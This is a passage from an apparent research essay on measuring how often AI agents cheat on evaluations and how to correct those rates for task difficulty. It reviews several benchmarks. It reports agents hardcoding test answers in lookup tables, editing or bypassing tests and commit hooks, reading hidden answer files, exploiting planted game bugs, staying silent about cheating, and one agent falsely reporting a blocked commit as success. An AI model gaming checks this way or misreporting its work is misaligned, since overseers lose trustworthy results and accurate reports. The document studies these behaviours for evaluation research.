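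In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui used variation in reward as the label. The study tested eight models and a Claude baseline on 20 bug fixes and small features from three large software projects, with three attempts per model at each task. The agents could read the code and propose a change but had no network access, and Gui removed the later versions of the code that contained the answer. The study therefore counts attempts to find a leaked answer, such as searching deleted project history or scanning the whole disk for a newer copy of the code.

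Gui used a high standard deviation of the reward over repeated runs as a sign that a task lay at the edge of what the models can do. Seven of the eight models tried to cheat on the task with a value of 1.025, which was to fix the debugging information that a compiler produces. Two models tried to cheat on a task with a value of 0.698. No model tried to cheat on two of the tasks with the lowest values, which were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a file-type label.

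But the reward varies just as little on a task that models almost always fail as on one they almost always solve. For a pass-or-fail reward with success probability p, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which is the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The two tasks without any cheating attempts look easy from their descriptions, so they are evidence that models rarely cheat on easy work. They don't show whether models also give up and report failure when a task is hopeless. To tell easy tasks from hopeless ones, an evaluator needs each model's average success rate as well as the variance of its reward.

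Gui's results also don't convert directly into harm rates. The tables list every kind of attempt seen in any of a model's three runs on a task, so a model that tries to cheat in 20 percent of runs would have an entry for about 49 percent of tasks, and one that tries in 50 percent of runs would have one for about 88 percent. Some entries aren't misconduct. For example, all eight models and the baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, searched the installed packages when asked to repair a faulty build. Gui considers this ordinary engineering.

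Opus 4.8 made no other attempts on the 20 tasks, although it often cheated on the cybersecurity puzzles that Kouremetis and colleagues used, where models could look up solutions online. Gui does not rank the models. Ranking them would require each model's p on each task, and three runs are too few to estimate it well.

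## Counting harm among the runs that failed

Estimating p for every model on every task takes many clean runs. An evaluator could try to avoid this by dividing each model's harmful runs by its failed runs. This seems to require only the logs from an ordinary shared suite, without building clean tasks or adjusting difficulty. For the two invented models at the start, the method recovers the propensities built into the example. The weak model misbehaved in 120 of the 600 runs it could not have completed honestly, or 20 percent, and the strong one in 30 of 100, or 30 percent.

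The method works in that example because we know which runs involved tasks that were too hard for the agent. Real logs record only whether a run passed the check, and a run that would have failed is recorded as a pass if the agent cheats successfully.

### Which runs count as failures

Suppose a model makes 100 runs and would have succeeded honestly in 50 of them. It cheats in 20 of the other 50, and 16 of those cheats pass the check. The log therefore has 66 passes and 34 failures. Only four of the 34 failures involve cheating, so the harm rate among them is about 12 percent, compared with 40 percent among the 50 runs that would not have succeeded honestly.

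The size of this error depends on how often the model's cheats pass. A model whose cheats always passed would have a rate of zero. If a second model also cheats in 20 of its 50 out-of-reach runs but only four of the cheats pass, it has 46 visible failures, of which 16 are harmful. Its rate is 35 percent, almost three times the first model's, although the two cheat equally often.

An evaluator can correct this by reviewing the passes and counting the dishonest ones as failures. The denominator is then every run that the model did not solve honestly, and the first model's rate is 20 of 50, or 40 percent. This rate is correct only because the model never cheats when it could have done the work. Suppose it also cheats in ten runs that it would have solved, and all ten pass. It now has 30 harmful runs among the 60 that it did not solve honestly, or 50 percent, although its rate on tasks it cannot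 solve is still 40 percent.

| Runs in the denominator | Cheats only when out of reach | With ten more cheats in solvable runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Visible failures | 4 of 34 (12%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Runs not solved honestly | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Runs that could not have succeeded honestly | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

If the reviewers find every cheat, the rate among runs not solved honestly can be too high but never too low, because each cheat on a problem the agent could have solved adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. The earlier hardcoding rates, 3.6 percent for Claude Code and 3.0 percent for Codex, used this denominator, so under the same assumption they are upper limits on how often the two agents hardcoded answers to problems they couldn't solve.

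### Sorting runs by what would have happened

Statisticians handle this kind of problem with principal stratification, which groups cases by how they would have turned out under different conditions. Here, the groups are the runs that would have succeeded without the exploit and those that would have failed. Cheating can't move a run from one group to the other, because the grouping depends on what would have happened if cheating had been impossible. As with the patients who would complete either treatment, nobody can observe which group a run belongs to.

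The evaluator can still work out limits. Let H be the raw harm rate on the suite and p the model's average honest solve probability. Let q₀ be the harm rate among runs that would have succeeded honestly and q₁ the rate among runs that would have failed. (These are the earlier r(p) and q(p), taken over the whole suite.) Then:

H = p × q₀ + (1 − p) × q₁

In the example with the ten extra cheats, H = 0.30 and p = 0.5, so q₁ = 0.6 − q₀. Since q₀ can't be negative, q₁ is at most 0.6. It could also be as low as 0, because all 30 cheats could have happened in runs that the model would have solved, which makes q₀ = 0.6. The true value of q₁ is 0.4, but an evaluator who knows only H and p can't rule out any value from 0 to 0.6.

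If we also assume that cheating is no more likely in solvable runs than in the others (q₀ ≤ q₁), the range here halves. H is a weighted average of q₀ and q₁, so q₁ must be at least H, which leaves 0.3 to 0.6. In general, under this assumption, q₁ lies between H and the smaller of H / (1 − p) and 1.

The assumption is plausible if agents cheat because they are stuck. If they cheat at the start, before they know how the work will go, the two rates may be about equal and q₁ will be near the bottom of the range. The assumption could also be wrong, because the skill that lets an agent solve a task may also help it notice an exploit.

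The range is widest for strong models. Suppose two models share the harm curve 0.3(1 − p). The weak one has p = 0.2 on every task and a harm rate of 24 percent, so its q₁ is between 24 and 30 percent. The strong one has p = 0.8 and a harm rate of 6 percent, so its q₁ could be anywhere from 6 to 30 percent. An evaluator couldn't tell whether the strong model misbehaves as often as the weak one when it can't succeed, or much less often.

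Recording how the honest runs ended makes a much better estimate possible. Let f be the share of all runs in which the model worked honestly and failed. If those runs would also have failed on the clean task, they all belong to the out-of-reach group, and the rest of that group must be cheats:

q₁ = 1 − f / (1 − p)

In the example, 30 of the 100 runs were honest failures and 50 were out of reach, so q₁ = 1 − 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.4, the correct value. This estimate still needs p from a clean task, so it loses the main advantage of counting failures.

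It also assumes that the exploit doesn't affect runs in which the agent stays honest. An agent might spend half its time looking for a leaked answer, find nothing and run out of time on a task it would otherwise have solved. If the evaluator doesn't class the search as harmful, the run counts as an honest failure. Five such runs in the example would raise f to 0.35 and lower the estimate to 30 percent.

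Small errors in p change the result a lot when p is high. For a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.06, the formula gives 40 percent. If the evaluator estimates p as 0.88, the formula gives 50 percent, and if they estimate it as 0.92, it gives 25 percent.

These choices can change which of two real models looks worse. The table applies them to the 23 cybersecurity puzzles from Kouremetis and colleagues. The last row counts a model as able to solve a puzzle honestly if it solved that puzzle cleanly when told to work legitimately. GPT-5.4 did so on nine puzzles and GPT-5.5 on 17.

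| Runs in the denominator | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 13 of 23 (57%) | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Visible failures | 5 of 13 (38%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Runs not solved honestly | 13 of 21 (62%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Runs out of honest reach, estimated | 6 of 14 (43%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

GPT-5.4 has a much higher raw rate, but the two models are level among runs not solved honestly, and GPT-5.5 is slightly higher in the last row. That last difference is too small to mean anything, because GPT-5.5's rate would be 40 percent if it had solved one more puzzle when told to work legitimately. But the large gap in raw rates could be mostly due to how often the puzzles were too hard for each model.

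### Telling cheating from honest mistakes

All of these rates require the evaluator to separate cheating from honest failure, which is often impossible from the score. Kezendirane illustrates this with three scripted runs of the bookkeeping task from the calibration rounds, here with six required orders. All three runs end with a perfect visible score but only half of the orders correct.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders correct | Score after repair |
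|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, but with two wrong quantities and evidence missing from one entry, then marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Entered three orders correctly, then marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Entered three orders correctly, then removed the other three from the report | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column comes from a counterfactual label, which compares the agent's score with the score it would have had without the manipulation. A program replays the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checks whether the agent used either of the two known exploits, which are removing unresolved orders and marking orders complete without evidence. It then restores the removed orders or clears the unsupported marks in the final state and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the exploit had inflated it. The first run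 has no exploit to undo, so the agent's mistakes count as errors rather than manipulation.

Kezendirane records attempts to cheat separately from successes. The Llama 8B model made 14 attempts in 60 runs, and 12 of them raised the score. Another 35 runs were honest failures, and in 29 of those the visible score overstated the agent's real progress. An evaluator who treated every inflated score as cheating would have wrongly counted those 29 runs.

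The result also depends on which exploits the evaluator looks for. Among runs not solved honestly, the 8B model attempted a known exploit in 14 of 49 (29 percent) and the 3B model, on its easier version of the task, in 4 of 166 (2 percent). These counts leave out runs where the only exploit the agent tried was padding the report with orders nobody had asked for, which can also raise the score. With padding included, the rates are 16 of 51 (31 percent) and 13 of 175 (7 percent), so their ratio falls from about twelve to about four.

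Counterfactual labels don't show whether the agent could have succeeded honestly, because the program repairs the final state without running the agent again. If an agent removed three orders from its report, the repair shows what the score would have been with those orders restored, but not whether the agent would have completed them if it had been unable to remove them. The evaluator still needs an estimate of p to judge that.

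SpecBench's measure of reward hacking includes honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The larger gaps of smaller models therefore may not mean that those models cheat more.

The clearest exploit came from a task to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same search had produced a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

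Most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points, because it could not handle queries that combined several features. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking. Weaker models produced more such programs, so their larger gaps are probably better evidence of weaker engineering than of dishonesty.

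Missing information also explains part of the gap. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL task dropped from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

Dividing by failed runs would make the confusion worse. Every model can pass nearly all of the visible tests, so almost any program that fails many of the hidden ones has a large gap between its visible and hidden scores. If that gap counts as harm, nearly all failed runs are harmful for every model, even when the agent worked honestly. To avoid this, the evaluator has to define harm by what the agent did, such as storing the expected outputs in a table.

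### Tasks that no model can solve

On an impossible task, p = 0 for every model, so the formula for H reduces to H = q₁. The raw harm rate is then already the rate among runs that could not have succeeded honestly, and evaluators don't need to estimate p or guess how a cheating run would have ended without the cheating.

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench this way, starting with 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software projects. They made two impossible versions of each task. In the one-off version, a single test expects the wrong answer. For example, in a problem about counting the integers in a range that meet certain conditions, one test expects 3 when the correct count is 2. In the conflicting version, the correct test stays and a second test expects a different result for the same input.

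A language model wrote these changes, so the researchers checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the original project and on the project with the correct fix. The tests should fail on both. The researchers removed any change whose tests passed on either version, which was 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions.

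The agent is told to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 percent and o3 on 39 percent. These headline results appear to be for the one-off SWE-bench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

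This trend is the opposite of SpecBench's, and ability may distort both. Honest mistakes worsen a model's result in SpecBench. ImpossibleBench counts only passes, so failed attempts to cheat don't count against a model. The higher rate among capable models could therefore be partly due to greater skill at cheating.

The pass rates in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) also count only the cheats that worked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7 percent of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 percent for Haiku 5.5. Sonnet's rate is an average of 43 percent on the one-off tasks, which have one faulty test, and zero on the conflicting tasks, which have two tests that contradict each other. All of its cheats were special cases written to satisfy the faulty test. A single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, so the zero doesn't show whether Sonnet tried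 to cheat on the conflicting tasks. The difference between Sonnet and Haiku on the one-off tasks is better evidence of how inclined each is to cheat, because they were about equally good at the original problems (29 of 30 and 57 of 60 solved) and a special case takes little skill to write.

Impossible tasks can have the same p but different rates of cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, although it could not solve either set honestly. In the SWE-bench setup, the agent had tools and could edit any file, including the tests, while in the LiveCodeBench setup it could only submit code and read which tests had failed.

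The instructions also greatly affect how often an agent cheats. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with the loosest prompt and 1 percent with the strictest. The loosest prompt told the agent to pass all the tests, so some of that cheating could have been obedience. But GPT-5 still cheated on over 85 percent of the tasks when the prompt dropped that instruction and asked only for a function that met the specification.

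Giving agents an honest alternative to cheating can change how models rank. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 cheated at nearly the same rates (54, 50 and 49 percent). When Zhong and colleagues let the agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9 percent and o3's to 12 percent, but Opus 4.1's fell much less. An evaluator measuring how models behave when they can't succeed should therefore decide whether to include this option.

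Even within one setup, SWE-bench, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs more time to understand a harder task, even just to cheat on it. Every impossible task has p = 0, so if agents also attempt to cheat less often on the harder ones, that is evidence against the sufficiency assumption. But the lower cheating rate could also arise if agents try equally often and fail more when the code is complicated.

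### When the agent repairs a faulty test

A careful programmer might also want to fix a contradictory test, so an agent that corrects one and says so has not necessarily been dishonest. In one SWE-bench task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an incorrect assertion and added a comment explaining why. This broke the rule against editing tests but left the test correct.

Ghosh saw the same thing in a pilot with a small Qwen model. When the instructions did not forbid editing tests, the model edited the contradictory one in 9 of 12 runs and reported the edit every time. When the instructions forbade editing and asked the model to say if the tests could not all pass, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Most of the apparent cheating in the first set was behavior that nobody had prohibited.

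Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, found that four of ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks had a broken test file that could not run, so an agent that changed the file may have been repairing it.

The objection is weaker for the newer Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated 52 times in Ghosh's first study of these models and never mentioned it unprompted. In eight of those cases, Sonnet had been told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. The models mostly wrote no visible text, and they named the special case every time Ghosh asked for a final report, so they were silent about the cheating rather than lying about it. Still, someone who looked only at the test results would have believed the code was correct.

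Evaluators can report disclosed and undisclosed cheating separately, and doing so can reverse a ranking. Bobadilla and colleagues required two models to give a reason for each action on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks. Mistral Large 3 cheated in 31 of 203 runs (15 percent) and Qwen3-235B in 18 of 197 (9 percent). Mistral disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons in all but one of those runs, and Qwen in all but four. Qwen therefore had the higher rate of undisclosed cheating (2 percent against 0.5), although five undisclosed cases are too few to rank the models with confidence.

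## Testing whether difficulty causes misconduct

Correcting a harm rate for difficulty makes sense only if difficulty changes how often agents misbehave. It could do so in several ways, and they don't all justify the same correction.

An agent may cheat because it expects to fail, in which case evaluators should match p, its chance of honest success. An agent may also cheat because honest work would take much longer than the exploit, even if the work would probably succeed. Evaluators should then match how much work the exploit saves. Or an agent may start honestly and cheat only after a setback, such as a failed test. A fair comparison would then look at what each model does after the same setback, which is close to counting harm among failed runs. Finally, harder tasks usually take more steps, and every step is another chance to cheat. If that explains the extra harm, evaluators should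 match run length or report harm per step.

All of these predict more harm on harder tasks, unless difficulty makes agents give up instead.

Low odds of success and the cost of honest work can also act together. Suppose full marks are worth V to an agent. Honest work costs W and succeeds with probability p, while the exploit costs E and succeeds with probability s. Let K be the agent's reluctance to cheat, in the same units as V. An agent that chose the option with the higher expected value would cheat when:

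(s − p) × V + (W − E) > K

If V = 10, s = 1 and E = 1, the left side is 7 on a task with p = 0.5 and W = 3, and 12 on a longer task with the same p but W = 8. An agent with K = 10 would cheat only on the longer task. For an agent like this, the sufficiency assumption holds only if exploits save the same amount of work on all tasks with the same p.

### Making games harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varied difficulty directly in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order. Five models played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 750 games. From the easiest level to the hardest, the number of guesses allowed in Wordle fell from six to two, the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi rose from three to seven, and the number of random moves used to shuffle the 15-puzzle rose from 5 to 50. In every game, the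 agent could cheat by reading a hidden file with the solution or by using a bug that the researchers had planted in the game's code.

For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each setting had only ten games, so the pattern across models and games is more convincing than any single rate.

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi changes several possible causes of misconduct at once. The shortest legal solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. The planted bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one, which cuts the minimum to 5 moves with three disks and 13 with seven. On the hardest level, the agent is therefore more likely to fail, has many more moves in which to cheat, and could save 114 moves by cheating instead of 2.

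Wordle is a cleaner test because its harder levels are shorter and only the chance of winning gets worse. If agents hack more on those levels, that is better evidence that they cheat because they expect to fail.

The published reasoning from one model fits this explanation. When it had only two guesses, it read the game's source code before making either, so it wasn't reacting to a wrong guess. It noticed that the program completes a short guess with letters from the secret word, planned to use this, and then found the answer file as well. In another game, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the system files for leaks because deduction seemed "unlikely with only one guess remaining". These are individual examples, though, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice.

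Raising the stakes had much less effect than raising the difficulty. The researchers compared a plain instruction to win with promises of reward and punishment, and with a warning that another model would replace the agent if it failed. Hack rates barely changed, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under greater pressure. If the agents had decided as the formula describes, a larger V should have made cheating more attractive. They may not have decided that way, or they may not have believed the warning.

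The researchers also had three of the models play Wordle in series of ten games, with memory of the earlier games in each series. The models often played several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again. This makes it unsafe to treat each game, or each step, as an independent chance to cheat. Two games with the same p can have very different harm rates if the agent has already found an exploit in one of them.

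### Making the honest work longer

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses more realistic work. Its four task families are building a data pipeline, finding faults in logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or as a chain. A program checks a record of the agent's commands and file access for exploits. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain IDs in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. It found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two calls.

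Each step has a standard version and a hard version with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, more decoys and more hidden checks. The median honest solution takes 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman concludes that even well-behaved models turn to exploits once honest work becomes complex enough compared with the shortcut.

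But longer runs alone could account for much of the increase. If an agent has the same chance c of starting an exploit at every tool call, its harm rate over n calls is:

h = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

For o3, a rate of 11.8 percent over 12 calls means c is about 1 percent. Over 23 calls, that gives a harm rate of 21.4 percent, slightly above the rate Thaman observed. The table repeats this calculation for other models.

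| Model | Standard version | Hard version, predicted from length | Hard version, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

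The extra calls are enough to explain the whole increase for the models that cheat most, so these models may be no more likely to cheat on any given call in the hard versions. The models that rarely cheat on the standard versions show a larger increase than the extra calls predict, but their standard rates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for DeepSeek-V3's standard rate extends to 2.6 percent, which would predict 4.9 percent on the hard version. The calculation is also rough, because the figures of 12 and 23 calls come from runs that succeeded without cheating, and an agent that cheats may finish sooner.

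The hard versions may also contain more opportunities to cheat. Thaman says the same exploits are available in both versions. However, the benchmark's more secure setup removes decoys, among other materials, to limit cheating, so adding decoys could add opportunities as well as difficulty.

Thaman varied task length separately by linking steps into chains. The exploit rate stayed low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. A constant chance of cheating per step would produce a smoother curve. If that chance were set to produce the 8.1 percent average that Thaman reports for five steps, the rate would be 3.3 percent for two steps and 11.2 percent for seven.

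Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. If that is right, an agent may cheat because it is unsure whether its work is good enough, even if the work would have passed. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, though, because there were only five chains per model at each length.

Difficulty explains much less of the variation between models. On the standard tasks, the models' success rates range only from 76 to 89 percent, while their exploit rates range from 0 to 13.9 percent. Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same success rate, at 88.5 and 87.9 percent. Some of o3's successes involved an exploit, but subtracting all of its exploit runs still leaves a success rate of 76.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash has that same success rate and an exploit rate of only 0.8 percent.

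A comparison within DeepSeek's models leads to a similar conclusion. V3 and R1-Zero share a base model but differ in their later training. R1-Zero's training relied on reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9 percent of runs and V3 in 0.6 percent, even though R1-Zero succeeded slightly more often. If a mismatch in difficulty explained the gap, R1-Zero would have cheated slightly less often than V3.

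### Changing the price of an honest alternative

Gerson and Aditya varied the price of an honest alternative to cheating rather than making the task harder. Their agents played chess, and tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board, against an engine they had almost no chance of beating without help. In tic-tac-toe, the agent gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a loss or draw. The agent could tamper with the game or buy a hint that revealed an optimal move. Gerson and Aditya ran 20 games at each hint price and compared how often the agent bought a hint with how often it tried to cheat, counting whichever came first.

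As hints deducted more points, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer of them and cheated more, with a roughly linear trend in both games. When a hint deducted 11 points, a win with one hint scored −1, no better than losing, and these three models almost never took one. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS, still often did. Their choices didn't follow the points, so a cost-benefit formula may describe strong models better than weak ones.

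For the stronger models, the experiment suggests a way to compare propensity without estimating p. If one hint is enough to win and cheating always works, an agent that stays honest loses the points deducted for the hint. By the formula, it should cheat when that deduction exceeds its reluctance, K. The deduction at which a model cheats as often as it takes hints would therefore measure K in points. In both games, GPT-5 was the most willing to give up points for hints, followed by o3 and then Gemini 3 Pro. This order did not appear without hints, when the models cheated either almost never or almost always.

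The hint price changes an agent's behavior without changing its chance of winning unaided, so evaluators who match p also need to give the models equally attractive honest alternatives. This effect doesn't strictly violate the sufficiency assumption, which allows each setup to have its own harm curve.

Gerson and Aditya also varied whether the agent won or lost a practice game first. At every hint price, o3 and GPT-5 both cheated more after losing than after winning. They also bought more hints. Merely telling the agent that it had lost had little effect on o3 and a weaker effect on GPT-5 than an actual loss. These results support the idea that agents react to how a run is going. They are also consistent with agents cheating because they expect to fail, since losing a real game is stronger evidence about the opponent than a sentence in the prompt.

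Events during a run can affect whether a model cheats even when they reveal nothing about the task. Gerson and Aditya restarted four of o3's runs 20 times from points before and after each action. In these runs, o3 was more likely to cheat after it tried to read the engine's code, even though the attempt failed and gave it no useful information. They found no such pattern for GPT-5.

### When agents give up instead

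The clearest evidence that difficulty can lead to giving up comes from an experiment with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a coding model that doesn't write out its reasoning. The agent had to add a file to a small Python package and save the change as a commit. Before committing, it had to write a hook, a script that runs a type checker and blocks the commit if the checker finds errors. The package already contained type errors, and the agent's instructions were to fix any that came up.

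The agent could fix the errors, get around the hook or stop without committing. Workarounds included deleting the hook, silencing the checker and using a command option that skips the hook. The experimenters ran the task 100 times with 10 errors, 100 times with 51 and 100 times with 258.

| Type errors | Honest commits | Workarounds | Gave up | Workarounds, share of commits | Workarounds, share of runs not solved honestly |
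|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 58 | 63% | 29% |
| 51 | 0 | 33 | 64 | 100% | 33% |
| 258 | 0 | 22 | 76 | 100% | 22% |

As tasks get harder, workarounds rise from 63 to 100 percent of commits, but only because the honest commits disappear. As a share of all runs, which is the harm rate, workarounds go from 25 to 33 percent and then down to 22, with no clear trend. This experiment therefore doesn't show that harder tasks caused more harm.

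The model did give up much sooner when there were more errors. Among the runs that gave up, 1 of 58 ended without any attempt at a repair when there were 10 errors, compared with 71 of 76 when there were 258. The median number of steps before giving up fell from 56 to 17, so the model also had fewer chances to cheat on the harder task.

Still, these results are weak evidence against a harm curve that falls as p rises. The model solved the easiest version honestly in only 15 percent of runs and never solved the others, so the experiment covers only the low end of the curve. If p was 15 percent on the easiest version, the invented curve 0.3(1 − p) predicts harm rates of 25.5, 30 and 30 percent. The experimenters calculate that they could reliably detect only changes of about 19 percentage points or more, about four times the predicted rise of 4.5 points.

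The result also depends on what counts as harm. In one run with 258 errors, the model reported that the blocked commit showed the hook was working, and treated the task as finished. The experimenters graded only what the model did to the files, so they counted this run as giving up. An evaluator who also counted misleading reports would find a higher harm rate, and that rate might rise with the number of errors.

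In a follow-up with 258 errors, the experimenters told the agent how they would score its work. The agent began repairs and checked them in 1 of 100 runs when only a complete solution earned credit, and in 41 of 100 when each fixed error earned credit. None of these runs finished the job, and there were 12 workarounds under each scoring rule. Offering partial credit greatly increased honest effort but had no visible effect on cheating.

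Other models respond to difficulty and scoring differently. On a similar version of the task with 258 errors, DeepSeek v4 Pro left the errors in place in 69 of 100 runs, usually by writing a hook that checked only the files in the current commit. The instructions weren't identical, so their wording could explain some of the difference from Qwen.

In another test, a faulty check required DeepSeek's program to classify 7 as not prime. The model hardcoded this wrong answer more often when a single failed check meant no reward than when an honest program would earn five sixths of the reward. An honest program had no chance of full marks in either case, so partial credit, rather than a change in p, reduced this model's cheating.

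### Less cheating on a harder benchmark

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate of hacking on harder problems. In its environment, a model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the numbers, the target or the code that checks the answer.

They first trained small open models to imitate about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the check, and tested some of the trained models on ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hacking rate of 38 percent on the HumanEval problems and 14 percent on the harder LeetCodeDataset.

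Khalifa and colleagues count hacks only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look safe. If anything, this should make hacking look more common on harder problems, where fewer programs are likely to pass honestly. Suppose 10 of every 100 programs pass by cheating. If another 70 pass honestly, the hacking rate is 12.5 percent, but if only 20 do, it is 33 percent. So if the model passed fewer of the harder problems, its successful hacks per attempt fell by a larger proportion than the drop from 38 to 14 percent suggests.

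This is evidence against a simple rule that harder problems lead to more cheating. However, the two collections differ in more than difficulty, and the measure leaves out failed attempts to cheat. It may also be harder to fake a solution to a complicated problem.

The training results also show that a model can learn to cheat on tasks it could have solved. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly. The version trained on those examples hacked about 96 percent. It must have hacked most of the puzzles that the other version could solve, even if it also hacked every puzzle that the other version couldn't. The hacking version's harm curve would be nearly flat, so matching p would make little difference to its harm rate. In contrast, Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini cheat occasionally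 when it couldn't find a correct answer.

### How far p can stand in for difficulty

These experiments support the sufficiency assumption only as an approximation for very similar tasks. Harm can change a lot even when p stays the same. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9 percent of another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that models cheat less when the exploit is harder to find. Matching p is most defensible when the tasks also have the same exploit, the same scoring rule and similar amounts of honest work, as in different settings of one game.

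A single slope for all models is harder to defend. In Thaman's data, which model's cheating increased more depends on the measure. o3's rate rose by more percentage points than DeepSeek-V3's, but its odds of cheating less than doubled, while V3's rose almost sevenfold. The odds roughly doubled among the seven models with the highest standard rates and rose between four- and sevenfold among the four with low but nonzero rates. These low rates are too uncertain to rule out a common slope on the log-odds scale. Thaman measured the increase in honest work, not the fall in each model's p, so the data don't give the slope of a harm curve.

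The other studies make a common slope less plausible. Qwen-3-Coder-30B mostly gave up when faced with more errors, and the model trained on cheating examples hacked almost everything. These differences are a good reason to let the slope vary between models in a regression.

Mismatched difficulty may not change the ranking when the gap between models is large. Opus 4.5 cheated in 1.2 percent of runs on the hard versions of Thaman's tasks, while o3 cheated in 11.8 percent on the standard ones. The mismatch favored o3, but it still cheated about ten times as often. When models are closer, the same mismatch can hide a difference. GPT-4o's rate of 4.1 percent on the hard versions is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.9 percent on the standard ones, but when both models faced the same version, Claude cheated two to four times as often.

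## Checking what still differs and reporting the result

Two models with the same p can still face different tests. One may find an exploit that the other misses, one may work for twice as long, or they may run in different harnesses. The test environments may also differ in security. When Thaman made the environment more secure, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, with no loss in task success.

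### Finding the exploit and acting on it

If a task has one exploit, a model's harm rate is the product of two shares:

h = e × a, where e is the share of runs in which the model finds the exploit, and a is the share of those runs in which it uses it.

In the earlier example of the text classifier with leaked test labels, the weak model misbehaved in 60 of 600 runs after calibration and the strong model in 90 of 600. If the weak model found the leaked file in 150 runs and the strong model in 360, then the weak model used the file in 40 percent of the runs where it found it, and the strong model in 25 percent. In that case, the strong model has the higher harm rate only because it finds the file more than twice as often.

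*CheatBench* provides evidence on both shares. Its agents do assignments such as locating a photograph or designing a protein. In each assignment, a planted clue, such as an old log file, points to a reference answer. Opening the answer counts as cheating, but seeing the clue doesn't. The researchers compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer models on 69 matched examples from four kinds of task. The two earlier models found fewer clues and cheated less often after finding one.

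A difference in p can't explain this result, because honest success was close to impossible for all five models. The protein checker accepts only the planted sequences, and the photograph checker uses random coordinates instead of the camera's location. The writing and business tasks require a near copy of the reference. But the agents didn't know this, and the newer ones may have realized sooner that honest work was failing. The earlier models sometimes cheated too. GPT-5 cheated on 95 percent of the photograph tasks and 5 percent of the protein tasks.

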